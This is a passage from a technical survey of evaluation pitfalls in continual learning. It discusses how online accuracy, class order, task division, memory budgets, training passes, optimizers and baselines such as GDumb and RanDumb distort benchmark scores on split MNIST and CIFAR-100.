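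Neural networks can exploit the same repetition. Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer on the most recent images. It reached 82% online accuracy on the landmark stream, but after training it classified only 5% of test images from the whole stream correctly. A network trained on images drawn evenly from everything seen so far reached 42% on the whole stream but only 34% online, so choosing between the two by online accuracy would favor OverAdapt even though it had forgotten nearly everything.

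One proposal is to measure *near-future accuracy*, which is accuracy on images slightly further ahead in the stream. The evaluator increases the distance until the blind classifier does no better than chance. On the landmark stream, that distance was 256 images. OverAdapt's score then fell by about 70 points, while the networks trained on evenly drawn images scored about the same as before. Methods that retained more of what they had learned also tended to have higher near-future accuracy.

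Their data were natural photo streams, and the labels in split benchmarks are even more regular. On split MNIST, repeating the last label gives about 50% online accuracy, because each task contains only two digits in nearly equal numbers. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the same strategy gives 10%, ten times the chance level over all classes. Plain sequential training learns each new pair of digits quickly, so its online accuracy on split MNIST could exceed 90% while its final average is about 20%.

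Looking further ahead would not fix this, because the labels on split MNIST stay predictable until the task ends, and the next task contains digits the model has never seen. Near-future accuracy makes sense only when classes recur, as they do in the photo stream and in the blurry part of i-Blurry. An ordinary class-incremental split still needs a separate test on old classes.

### Relearning from a few examples

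All these measures test what a model can do without retraining. Psychologists have found that people relearn forgotten material much faster than they learn new material, which shows that some memory remained. Inamdar and colleagues looked for this relearning effect in continual learners.

They trained networks on split MNIST with five tasks and on CIFAR-100 with ten and twenty, and saved a copy after each task. Before testing a copy on any task, they fine-tuned it with ten gradient updates on $k$ training examples from that task, with $k$ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. They then tested it on that task's full test set. The split sequences were task-incremental, so the model also had the task label.

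With no examples, plain sequential training was often close to chance on earlier tasks, far below replay. With $k = 5$, it recovered much of its lost accuracy and approached the replay methods. The same number of examples and updates raised accuracy much less on tasks the network had not yet learned. Without this comparison, the recovery might only show that ten updates on a few digits are enough to learn an easy task from scratch. The larger gain on old tasks suggests that the network still had useful knowledge of them.

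How much the extra updates help is less certain than it looks. Inamdar and colleagues define $k$ once as the number of examples per task and once as the number per class. On twenty-task CIFAR-100, which has five classes per task, $k = 5$ could therefore mean 5 or 25 images per task. They also set the learning rate for these updates separately for different methods and datasets, which can also affect the comparison.

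One measure of how quickly a model benefits from examples is the area under the curve of its error against $k$, after rescaling its worst error to 1 and its best to 0. A lower value means that the improvement came earlier. Plain training adapted faster than the replay methods by this measure. However, the rescaling ignores how much the model improved, so a model that quickly goes from 20% to 22% accuracy can look better than one that climbs steadily from 20% to 80%.

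A network that scores near chance on an old task may have lost the features it needs, or it may still have them but no longer connect them to the right answers. Five examples can repair the connection but are unlikely to rebuild the features. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in language models, where part of the measured forgetting is a recoverable loss of alignment with the task and the underlying knowledge survives.

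Because the experiments used task labels, they show only that networks can recover the ability to distinguish classes within a task, not that a few examples restore the ability to tell a 1 from a 2 when those digits come from different tasks. Łapacz and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks and no task label, replacing the output layer with class averages raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2% using only stored images for the old classes, and to 38.8% using all the training images. The features therefore contained information about old classes that the output layer did not use, though most images were still misclassified even at the higher accuracy.

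### Answering without a reminder

Inamdar and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might adapt a model to the current task instead of replaying old examples throughout training. This could work for a robot that returns to a familiar building and can collect a few labelled pictures before it starts. The robot can identify its location, has time to adapt, and will stay long enough to benefit.

A classifier that receives single images in random order has none of these advantages. Choosing the right reminder for a picture of a 2 requires knowing that the picture belongs to the task 2/3, and a task-agnostic test withholds that information. The classifier would also need a small store of labelled images from every old task, much like a replay buffer. Ten updates on 2s and 3s might also lower the scores for the other digits. The experiment did not measure this effect because it tested each adapted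 copy only on the task that copy had just revisited.

Accuracy without examples is still the score that matters for such a classifier, even if it retains the knowledge it needed for the answers it got wrong. The few-shot result is more useful for deciding how to repair the model. If the network's features are intact, it may need only a new output layer. Otherwise, it has to train on the old data again.

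## How class order and task division change the result

Papers on class-incremental learning usually test a method on three to five random class orders and report the mean and standard deviation. The class order determines which classes share a task and which task comes first. Changing it can shift the final accuracy by several points, and in small experiments by more than twenty, even if the method, images and amount of training stay the same.

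### All 90 orders of six classes

Lai and colleagues measured the effect on a problem small enough to try every task division and order. They divided the first six classes of CIFAR-100 (apple, aquarium fish, baby, bear, beaver and bed) into three tasks of two. There are 15 ways to pair up six classes and 6 ways to order three pairs, which makes 90 streams. They trained each method on all 90 and compared the results with those from three random seeds that many papers use (0, 42 and 1993).

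The table gives final accuracy in percent. HiDe-Prompt and CODA-Prompt, like L2P, learn prompts for a pretrained network. RanPAC also starts from a pretrained network but classifies images with stored class prototypes. EWC and iCaRL trained their networks from scratch.

| Method | Hardest of 90 orders | Easiest of 90 orders | Range over the three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5 | 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 |
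| CODA-Prompt | 64.7 | 87.0 | 76.8 to 81.8 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |
| EWC | 12.5 | 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 |
| iCaRL | 36.3 | 53.3 | 43.0 to 43.0 |

The paper's main example is HiDe-Prompt, with a gap of "up to 20%" between the easiest and hardest orders. The exact gap is 18.7 points, and CODA-Prompt and EWC have larger ones. For iCaRL, all three seeds gave 43.0%, so the usual summary would show no variation, although accuracy ranged over 17 points across the 90 orders. RanPAC's results on its easiest and hardest orders differ by only two of the 600 test images, probably because class prototypes are much the same whatever order the classes arrive in.

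Some of this spread is ordinary variation between training runs. Lai and colleagues do not report how much results vary when the same order is run repeatedly. Even if only chance separated the 90 results, the highest and lowest would be about five standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 4 points would be enough to produce a 20-point gap. But chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most methods did better on orders in which successive tasks were more alike.

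Task order affects accuracy even when the tasks are fixed. In *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026) trained networks on domain-incremental split MNIST in all 120 orders of the same five tasks. EWC averaged 79.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points across orders. Experience replay with 50 stored images averaged 89.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. For EWC, the mean of three random orders would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Their standard deviations for CIFAR-100 are 17 to 24 points, but these seem to describe accuracy on individual tasks instead of the final average.

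Nag and colleagues also propose a remedy called HTCL, which collects a few tasks at a time, trains a copy of the network on every possible order of those tasks, and merges the best copy into a main network that changes more slowly. On split MNIST, HTCL cut the standard deviation of one replay method from 5.6 to 1.8 points but took about four times as long. However, it needs the data of several tasks at once, so it solves an easier problem than the baselines.

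### Choosing an easy and a hard order

Lai and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol called EDGE, which also uses three orders: one meant to be easy for a continual learner, one meant to be hard, and one random.

EDGE needs only the names of the classes. The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each name into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as the similarity of the two classes. For an order $O$ that divides $N$ classes into $K$ tasks, with $C_i$ the classes in task $i$, the similarity score is

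$$S(O) = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{c\in C_i}\ \sum_{c'\in C_{i+1}} \text{Sim}(c,c').$$

The score is based on the sum of the similarities between each class and every class in the next task. Suppose the classes are apple, pear, bus and truck, with a similarity of 0.9 between the two fruits and between the two vehicles, and 0.2 between every other pair. If the first task is apple and pear and the second is bus and truck, the similarities add up to 0.8 and the score is 0.4. If the first task is apple and bus and the second is pear and truck, they add up to 2.2 and the score is 1.1. EDGE treats the first order as hard and the second as easy. With a hundred classes it can't check every order, so it clusters the class names and builds the sequence one task at a time, which takes about half a second.

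The reasoning is that a network forgets less when the next task resembles the current one because its weights have to change less. This conflicts with Farquhar and Gal's view that resemblance between tasks makes a test demanding. A network that learns apples in one task and pears in another never trains to tell them apart, which should lower its accuracy when it is tested without task labels. In the 90-order experiment, accuracy rose with the similarity score for most methods, so the reduction in forgetting usually outweighed the difficulty of telling similar classes apart.

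For HiDe-Prompt, EDGE's hard and easy orders gave accuracies of 73.0% and 90.8%, close to the true extremes. For EWC, its hard order matched the lowest accuracy exactly, but its easy order reached only 28.2%, 11 points below the best order. Lai and colleagues also tested EDGE on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. L2P's accuracy there ranged from 66.2% to 68.6% over the three usual seeds and from 59.8% to 76.0% over the EDGE orders. In a separate test of L2P on 600 random orders of the bird classes, only six gave lower accuracy than EDGE's hard order, and none gave higher accuracy than its easy one.

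The differences were much smaller on the full CIFAR-100. Across twelve methods, the gap between the best and worst EDGE orders ranged from 0.4 to 8.0 points. CODA-Prompt had a 22-point gap on six classes but a gap of less than one point on 100 classes. For two methods, the three random seeds gave a wider range than EDGE did. A stream of 100 classes contains many more class combinations, so a single unlucky pairing probably matters less. The 20-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary split CIFAR-100 scores depend on class order.

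EDGE also summarizes its three orders by their mean and standard deviation, which are hard to interpret because two of the orders are meant to be extreme. For L2P on the bird photographs, this standard deviation was 6.7 points. L2P scored between 57.5% and 72.3% on all 600 random orders, which suggests that the standard deviation across all orders is about 2.4 points or less if the scores follow a normal distribution. Reporting the easy and hard scores separately is more informative.

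### How many orders are enough?

Lai and colleagues also argue that random sampling is impractical because there are so many possible orders. A hundred classes in ten tasks can be arranged in

$$|\Omega| = \frac{100!}{(10!)^{10}} \approx 10^{92}$$

ways. They want the mean accuracy over $L$ random orders to be within $\varepsilon$ of the mean over all orders, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out a correction that is negligible here, their theorem requires

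$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), they conclude that about 20,000 orders are necessary, but their formula gives about 10,800 for $10^{92}$ possible orders. They get the larger figure from an approximation that greatly overstates the number of possible orders.

The more serious problem is that $|\Omega|$ does not belong in the formula. It comes from a union bound, which the proof uses to make the guarantee hold for $|\Omega|$ separate statements at the same time. Estimating the mean involves only one statement, that the sample mean is close to the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case directly. For accuracies between 0 and 1,

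$$P\bigl(|\text{sample mean} - \text{true mean}| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2L\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives

$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4,$$

so 185 orders are enough, however many exist. For the same reason, an opinion poll does not need a larger sample in a larger country.

Even 185 is a pessimistic estimate, because it allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. If every order gave an accuracy within the same 20-point range, the requirement would be multiplied by $0.2^2$, reducing it to 8 orders. A second theorem in the paper accounts for the range, and Lai and colleagues use it to argue that about 50 orders are enough when the range is 10 points. But with that range, any single order is already within 10 points of the mean.

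A tolerance of 10 points is too coarse for comparing most methods. If the standard deviation across orders is 2 points, about what iCaRL had over the three seeds on the full CIFAR-100, estimating the mean to within 1 point takes about 16 orders, which is more than most papers use but far fewer than 20,000. Random sampling also does not tend to overestimate the mean, contrary to what Lai and colleagues suggest. A set of three seeds can give a mean that is too high or too low, but these errors average out over many such sets.

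Three seeds are much worse at showing the spread. The paper's standard deviation formula divides by the number of orders, so with three orders whose results follow a bell curve, it gives on average only about 72% of the true value. Three random orders also have an 86% chance of missing the hardest 5% of all orders. An experimenter needs 59 random orders for a 95% chance of including at least one of the hardest 5%, and 299 for the same chance of including one of the hardest 1%. Testing a deliberately hard order can reveal a similar weakness in one run, which is the best argument for EDGE.

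Such weaknesses matter to someone whose system will learn the classes in only one order, which they cannot choose. On the bird photographs, RanPAC and another pretrained method, MOS, both scored about 89% over the random seeds. Over the EDGE orders, MOS ranged from 87.7% to 90.2% and RanPAC only from 89.3% to 89.9%. A cautious user would choose RanPAC, although MOS's best score was higher.

### The number of classes per task

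*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that published versions of split CIFAR-100 have between 2 and 50 classes per task. When the test withholds the task label, the number of classes per task has no effect on joint training but can have a large effect on a continual learner.

When Li and colleagues reproduced published results with their software library, they ran several methods on CIFAR-100 with more than one task size. EWC's final accuracy was 11.0% with ten tasks of ten classes and 20.6% with five tasks of twenty. It nearly doubled because the last-task floor doubles when the last task holds twice as many classes. With the same change, WA, a replay method, improved from 51.6% to 58.6%, while RanPAC rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. OCM, another replay method, also changed little, scoring 43.9% with ten classes per task and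 42.8% with two.

The extreme case of task division is one class per task. Korte and colleagues cite work by Ameya Prabhu and colleagues in which methods that learn prompts collapsed in this setting.

Smaller tasks make the final choice easier when the model has the task label at test time, but they also create more boundaries at which a model without the label can lose old classes. A paper can therefore report high accuracy on a fifty-task stream because the label makes the choice easier, and that accuracy is little evidence of how well the method would do without the label.

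### Similar classes together or apart

Two streams with five classes per task can differ in how similar the classes within each task are. A superclass split of CIFAR-100 puts all five kinds of tree in the same task, whereas a random group of five classes has about a 64% chance of containing no two from the same superclass.

With the task label, the superclass split should be harder than the random split, since the model has to tell five kinds of tree apart rather than, as might happen with a random split, a willow, a bus and three animals. Without the label, the model also has to find the right task, which should be easier when every class in the task is a tree. TAME's selector, for example, found the right expert more often on superclasses than on groups of consecutive classes.

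EDGE's hard orders resemble superclass splits because they keep similar classes together. The results on the full CIFAR-100 suggest that this grouping lowers most methods' scores by a few points at most. Hard orders also place dissimilar tasks next to each other, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of grouping. Korte and colleagues cite a related result from Gaganpreet Jhajj and Fuhua Lin, who divided a knowledge graph (a network of facts) into tasks. Forgetting was about 9.8 points higher when they grouped the facts by type of relation than when they divided them at random.

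Li and colleagues raise the opposite concern, arguing that tasks made of related classes give a model a shortcut because the task's context makes its classes easier to learn. To remove this shortcut, they pooled the classes of five datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN and the letters of notMNIST), shuffled them and divided them into "category-randomized" tasks. One task might contain the digit 7, dogs and airplanes. They compared this stream with one in which each dataset is a separate task. The table shows the final accuracy of some of the methods, in percent.

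| Method | One dataset per task | Category-randomized tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| L2P | 64.7 | 47.6 |
| iCaRL | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| EWC | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| LwF | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9 | 76.8 |

Of the 20 methods they tested, seven lost at least 8 points and two gained at least 8. The largest losses were among methods with pretrained networks, but MoE-Adapter4CL, which adds small trainable modules to a pretrained network, had the largest gain, about 24 points. These results do not fit a general claim that related classes inflate continual learning scores.

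The comparison also changes two things at once, because mixing the datasets makes the classes within a task less alike and the tasks more alike. With one dataset per task, the style of an image almost identifies its task, since a colour photograph of a house number can only come from SVHN. This helps a method such as DualPrompt select the right prompt. After mixing, house numbers appear in several tasks, so their style no longer identifies a single prompt. RanPAC's loss of 29 points is harder to explain, given how little class order affected it in the experiments of Lai and colleagues.

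By EDGE's rule, mixing should have helped, because it makes successive tasks more similar. L2P's results fit that rule on the bird photographs, but here mixing hurt L2P, possibly because the birds differ in fairly subtle ways, whereas the five datasets differ in colour, background and drawing style, which make tasks easy to identify.

Neither of these streams is split CIFAR-100. A random CIFAR-100 task may already combine classes as different as a tree, a truck and a baby, although Li and colleagues treat an ordinary CIFAR-100 split as semantically uniform because all its classes come from one dataset. The drops they measured therefore do not show how much a random CIFAR-100 split overstates a method's ability.

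### Moving the boundaries without changing the model

In all of these comparisons the images arrive in a different order, so the network learns something different. Korte and colleagues consider changing only the division into tasks while keeping the stream the same. They argue that if the learner never sees the boundaries, moving them cannot affect its weights or predictions. Measured forgetting and transfer can still change, because both are calculated by comparing accuracies before and after a boundary.

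In the invented accuracy matrix for split MNIST, for example, a network with one output head trained without any information about the task boundaries. It ended with accuracies of 66%, 24%, 58%, 82% and 95% on the five pairs of digits, and its average forgetting was 30 points. We could treat the first two pairs as one task containing the digits 0 to 3 without changing the order of the training images.

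The first boundary now comes after the network has learned the 3s. At that point its accuracy was 90% on 0 and 1 and 96% on 2 and 3, so it scored 93% on the merged task. At the end it scored the mean of 66% and 24%, which is 45%. The merged task therefore lost 48 points. The other two earlier tasks still lost 6 and 10, so average forgetting is now

$$\frac{48 + 6 + 10}{3} = 21.3.$$

Merging the third and fourth pairs has the opposite effect. Accuracy on the merged task falls from 78% to 70%, a loss of 8 points, and average forgetting becomes $(32 + 72 + 8)/3 = 37.3$ points. The table compares the three divisions, assuming equal numbers of test images for each digit.

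| Division into tasks | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Mean accuracy over tasks | Accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs | 30.0 | −29.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Digits 0 to 3 merged | 21.3 | −20.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Digits 4 to 7 merged | 37.3 | −37.3 | 63.8 | 65.0 |

The network is identical in every row. Most of the change comes from the weighting. The first merger counts two badly forgotten pairs as one task, and the second does the same for two well-retained pairs. Weighting the tasks by their number of classes would restore the mean accuracy to 65.0% in both cases and raise forgetting after the first merger back to 28 points. The remaining 2 points come from the loss on 0 and 1 while the network was learning 2 and 3, which the formula no longer counts because it now happens inside a task.

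Only some methods depend on where the task boundaries fall. Moving a boundary changes how multi-head networks, EWC and LwF train, because they all use the boundaries. Korte and colleagues call replay the strongest case of this dependence because the division decides which images enter and leave the buffer. That holds for buffers that reserve space for each task, but not for reservoir sampling, which ignores the boundaries. A method that uses reservoir sampling can train in exactly the same way under any division.

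The argument also depends on the images keeping their original order. An experimenter who merges the first two of split MNIST's five tasks would normally shuffle the digits 0 to 3 together. The network would then see 1s and 2s in the same batch, which would change its weights as well as its forgetting score.

### Experiments with moving boundaries

Korte and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. The teacher's weights move gradually along a fixed path, so the correct outputs drift over time. They divided this path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, each time training the student on 10,000 examples in total. They then measured the student's error at each point along the path.

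With more tasks, the student's errors were higher on the parts of the path least like the final task and lower on the parts most like it. Reversing the order of 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors, and after shuffling the tasks, the errors no longer depended on position along the path. A longer path, which makes the teacher change more, raised the final error.

These results show that dividing a gradual change more finely can alter what a network retains, but they do not test the argument about invisible boundaries. The teacher stays fixed within each task, so a student with five tasks trains on data from five versions of the teacher, while a student with fifty tasks trains on different data, from fifty versions. The experiment also reports final error instead of forgetting. A direct test would train one network and recompute its scores under several divisions, as in the split MNIST example.

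Filat and colleagues tested a case closer to a realistic one, forecasting network traffic, though they also used no split image data. For experience replay, the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, was 13.0 with tasks of 9 days, 10.9 with 30 days and 30.9 with 44 days. Backward transfer was positive with tasks of 9 and 30 days and negative with 44 days, so the same method appeared to get better or worse on old data depending on task length. But they also rescaled the forecast quantity separately within each task, dividing it by its largest training value. Moving a boundary therefore changed both the numbers the network trained on and the scale of its errors, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect on the metrics alone.

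## Memory, training passes and pretraining: why published scores are hard to compare

Four papers from 2026 report results on split CIFAR-100, and one of them, *CARES*, uses two versions of it. The table shows the memory, training passes and pretraining each paper's models had.

| Paper | Tasks × classes per task | Task label at test time | Stored images | Passes per task | Pretraining | Main score |
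|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARES*, first protocol | 20 × 5 | yes | 100 | 1 | only in the network that selects images to store | about 61.5% at the end |
| *CARES*, second protocol | 5 × 20 | no | 200 to 2,000 | 1 | as above | 14.3% to 25.2% at the end |
| *Prototype Latent World Model Replay* | 20 × 5, 10 × 10 and 5 × 20 | no | 0 | 10 | frozen network trained on ImageNet | 31.6%, 37.1% and 43.1% at the end |
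| *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* | 20 × 5 | no | 0 | 10 | none | average online accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 × 10 | not specified in the main text | 0 in most runs | 10 to 100 | none reported | accuracy and forgetting, shown in plots |

Accuracies from different papers in this table are not directly comparable. The closest match is between the growth paper and the twenty-task setup in the prototype paper. Both use five classes per task and ten passes, with no stored images and no task label at test time. But one network starts from random weights and the other from ImageNet features. The growth paper also reports accuracy on batches as they arrive, rather than on all classes at the end.

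The five-task rows are also hard to compare, so they don't show that prototypes work better than replay. *CARES* reaches 25.2% with 2,000 stored images, and the prototype method reaches 43.1% with none, a gap of 18 points. But both papers also tested iCaRL with five tasks, 2,000 stored images and no task label, and its scores differed by 21 points, from 12.3% in *CARES* to 33.1% in the prototype paper. The number of passes, the network and the blurred task boundaries in *CARES* could all contribute to the difference.

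The same name may also refer to different methods. Both papers list a baseline called DER, with scores of 24.8% and 43.6% under the same conditions. In *CARES*, DER is Dark Experience Replay, which stores the network's old outputs along with the images. The prototype paper cites Dark Experience Replay but describes a method that expands the network, which matches a different method with the same initials.

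Ten passes are also few for some baselines. In the prototype paper, which deliberately used a short training schedule, iCaRL's average incremental accuracy over ten tasks was 40.3%. Li and colleagues got 63.7% with the original settings, using the same type of network and number of stored images.

Scores are safer to compare within one protocol. With 2,000 stored images, the method in *CARES* reaches 25.2% accuracy and ordinary experience replay reaches 20.8%, and the two runs differ only in how they choose which images to keep. *CARES* warns against comparing absolute accuracies across its protocols.

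### What a memory budget counts

A common budget is 100 stored images per class, which is 1.7% of the training set on MNIST (1,000 of 60,000 images) and 20% on CIFAR-100 (10,000 of 50,000). The buffers differ even more in storage size. At one byte per pixel value, an MNIST image takes 784 bytes and a colour CIFAR image takes 3,072, so the buffers need about 0.8 MB and 31 MB. Van de Ven and colleagues used this budget for replay on both datasets, so their CIFAR-100 score for experience replay was obtained with a fifth of the training data stored in memory.

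The number of stored images also doesn't determine how much memory they use, because that depends on the storage format. Hsu and colleagues gave replay the same amount of memory that online EWC and SI need for their extra parameters, about 1.14 million 32-bit values. With MNIST images padded to 32 by 32 pixels, this was enough for about 1,100 images with 32-bit pixels or 4,400 with 8-bit pixels. On class-incremental split MNIST, switching to 8-bit pixels raised accuracy from 90.8% to 95.6%, which closed about 70% of the gap to joint training (97.5%).

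Storing pixels in 8 bits instead of 32 also changed the ranking. With 32-bit pixels, simple replay scored below GEM (92.2%) and below RtF, a method that generates its replay images (92.6%). With 8-bit pixels, it beat both by at least three points. GEM also stores images, so it might have improved with the same change. MNIST pixels have only 256 possible values, so storing them in 8 bits loses no information. Without the padding, the same memory would have held about 5,800 images.

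A method that stores no images can still use a lot of memory. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay*, each class has several prototypes, and each prototype has a mean and a variance for every feature. The standard ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so one prototype needs 1,024 numbers, or 4,096 bytes at 32 bits. That is more than a CIFAR image takes up, but the paper's results table lists the method's buffer as zero. The generative methods of van de Ven and colleagues also store no images, but they used up to three times as many parameters as the other methods. For this reason, the group thinks direct comparisons between stored images and generative models may be arbitrary.

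*CARES* uses much more memory than its buffer size suggests. Its first protocol allows 100 stored images, which take about 0.3 MB. During a task, the method also keeps up to 200 candidate images in a temporary pool and chooses among them with a frozen Inception-V3 network, whose more than 20 million weights take over 80 MB. This extra memory may not matter on a server that already has the network loaded, but on a small sensor the network could be the largest item in memory.

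Li and colleagues tried to put all these memory requirements on one scale, the *unified memory budget*, which is the number of megabytes a method needs beyond its main network, including images, features, old copies of the model, added modules and prompts. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's score rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. At one byte per pixel value, 100 MB would hold about 32,500 images, or 65% of the training set, which makes the experiment close to joint training.

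Pretrained methods needed much less additional memory. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6% with 16.0 MB and CODA-Prompt reached 83.8% with 15.7 MB. L2P used more than 440 MB and did worse than CODA-Prompt on every dataset. That figure is hard to reconcile with the group's description of prompts as extremely efficient storage. A pool of prompts is tiny, so most of the 440 MB must come from something else, which means that even a budget in megabytes depends on what the researchers decide to include.

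The largest omission is the main network, which Li and colleagues leave out so that methods with different networks can be compared on what they add. This makes sense for comparing two methods on the same transformer, but it favors transformers over small networks trained from scratch. ViT-B/16, the transformer used by RanPAC and L2P, has about 86 million weights and takes about 340 MB, while the entire CIFAR-100 training set takes 154 MB. Someone with room for the transformer could instead store every training image and retrain a small network whenever new classes arrived. The transformer may still be the better choice because of its accuracy or because privacy rules forbid storing images, but it doesn't save space on this benchmark.

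### One pass through the data

Li and colleagues also tested methods with a single training pass in batches of ten images. The table compares final accuracy (%) on class-incremental CIFAR-100 in these tests and in their reproductions of the original settings, which usually allow several passes. The two columns come from separate experiments, so other settings may also differ.

| Method | Pretrained transformer | Original settings, ten tasks | Single pass |
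|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | no | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| WA | no | 51.6 | 9.5 |
| DualPrompt | yes | 83.2 | 76.2 |
| L2P | yes | 82.9 | 79.1 |
| CODA-Prompt | yes | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| RanPAC | yes | 91.8 | 88.1 |

The replay method WA loses more than 40 points, while the pretrained methods lose between 4 and 7. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to detect edges, textures and shapes during its one pass. A frozen pretrained transformer already provides these features, so only a small number of weights need training.

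EWC's single-pass result on CIFAR-10 points to poor learning as well as forgetting. It scored exactly 10.00% with no variation between runs, which is what a network gets if it assigns every image to the same class. A network that had learned the last two classes well and forgotten the other eight would have scored nearly 20%.

Some methods designed for a single pass do better. ER-ACE, a replay method that limits how much new classes disturb old ones, scored 24.7% on CIFAR-100, and OCM scored 41.2%. Li and colleagues list OCM among the pretrained methods in this comparison, but its network was probably trained from scratch, because it scored only 2.1% on ImageNet-R, a harder dataset on which every other method in that group scored above 60%. If so, 41.2% is the best single-pass result without pretraining.

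The number of passes is also a poor measure of computation. On a twenty-task split of Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset, *CARES* took 0.39 hours to make one pass, while OCS, another way to select images for replay, took 8.8 times as long. On split CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues could not run FROMP because it required too much computation, so a method may be missing from a table even if it is accurate.

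*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi et al., 2023) proposes a stream that keeps moving while the model trains, so a method that takes twice as long per batch trains on fewer batches. On 39 million photographs labelled with their locations, a simple baseline beat more elaborate methods under this rule. Evaluations on split MNIST and split CIFAR-100 normally pause the stream while the model trains, so extra computation doesn't lower a method's score.

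### The optimizer

Switching optimizers can change a baseline's score by more than the method under test does. On domain-incremental split MNIST, Hsu and colleagues got 55.2% from plain sequential training with Adam and 63.2% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). EWC, also trained with Adam, scored 58.9%, which is 3.7 points above the Adam baseline but 4.3 points below the SGD baseline. The learning rates also differed between the two baselines, so SGD's gain may come partly from the size of the updates.

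L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards its old value with equal strength, did better than EWC without estimating which weights matter. It reached 66.0%, about seven points higher, although its results varied considerably between runs. This suggests that much of the benefit on this test comes from limiting how far the weights move, which a less aggressive optimizer also does.

In the class-incremental version, the last-task floor hides the optimizer's effect, so a researcher who tested only that version would conclude that the optimizer made no difference.

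Zheng and colleagues varied only the learning-rate schedule on split CIFAR-100. One schedule kept the rate constant at $c$. Another lowered it within each task and reset it at every boundary. The last never reset it, so that at step $t$ of task $\tau$, with $N$ steps per task, the rate was

$$\eta_{\tau,t} = \frac{c}{(\tau-1)N + t + 1}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and 3,550 steps per task, this rate is about 0.000003 when the tenth task begins, whereas the schedule with resets returns to 0.1. The network can hardly change at such a low rate, so forgetting stayed near zero under the continuously falling schedule. This schedule also gave the lowest accuracy of the three, because the network learned little from later tasks.

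The learning-rate schedule also determined whether a continual learning method appeared useful. GEM had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting under the constant rate and under the schedule with resets. Under the continuously falling rate, GEM, A-GEM and plain training had similarly low accuracy. Results from that schedule alone could suggest that GEM's gradient corrections have no effect.

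Papers may also tune the learning rate for some methods and not others. In the continual learning tests in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, the networks that add or remove units use the best of three learning rates, while the ordinary network keeps a reference value. This can favor the new methods, as the tuning problem with EWC's penalty can, but on a smaller scale.

### GDumb: training on the buffer alone

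A replay method may score well because of the images it stored, not because of anything else it learned from the stream. Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tested this in *GDumb* (2020) with a baseline that uses the stream only to fill a buffer.

GDumb stores images as they arrive until the buffer is full. After that, it accepts a new image only if its class has less than an equal share of the buffer, and makes room by discarding a random image from the class with the most stored images. On split MNIST, the digits end up with equal shares, as they would under a quota for each task, but GDumb needs only class labels, not task labels or boundaries.

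GDumb does not train a network during the stream. Before each test, it trains a new network from random weights on only the buffer, with all stored classes mixed together. GDumb cannot forget in the usual sense because each network trains only once.

With 4,400 stored images, GDumb reached about 98% on class-incremental split MNIST. Hsu and colleagues got 95.6% from replay with the same number of stored images, although their network also trained on the other 55,600. The training recipes differ, so the extra images did not necessarily cause the lower score. Still, GDumb's result shows that 7% of the MNIST training set is enough for a score near that of joint training. A replay method with a buffer this large can therefore score very well on split MNIST without solving any problem that comes from learning in stages.

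Prabhu, Torr and Dokania found that GDumb matched or beat many recent methods in most of the settings they tried, including some the other methods were designed for. They therefore questioned the field's progress. This inference is strongest when a method has the same buffer as GDumb and still loses, because the experiment then gives no evidence that training throughout the stream was worthwhile.

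GDumb discards everything outside the buffer, so it should struggle when the buffer is small and the images are varied. In the first protocol of *CARES*, for example, a buffer of 100 on CIFAR-100 has one image per class by the end. A network trained from scratch on those images will classify poorly, and a method that beats GDumb there has clearly learned something from the other 49,900 images. GDumb is therefore most informative as a check on methods when the buffer is large and the dataset is easy.

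Another objection is that GDumb has no usable model until it trains one, and it has to retrain from scratch for every later test. Testing it 50 times during a stream takes 50 complete training runs. It has the same weakness as the late learner in the earlier example of accuracy over time. This may not matter for a system that receives new classes once a month and can retrain overnight.

### RanDumb: features that never learn

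GDumb tests whether a method needs the stream, and a later baseline tests whether it needs to learn features. In *RanDumb* (2024), Prabhu, Shiven Sinha and colleagues replaced the trained layers of a network with a random transformation that they fixed before seeing any data. It turns the raw pixels $x$ into a long list of features such as

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wx + b),$$

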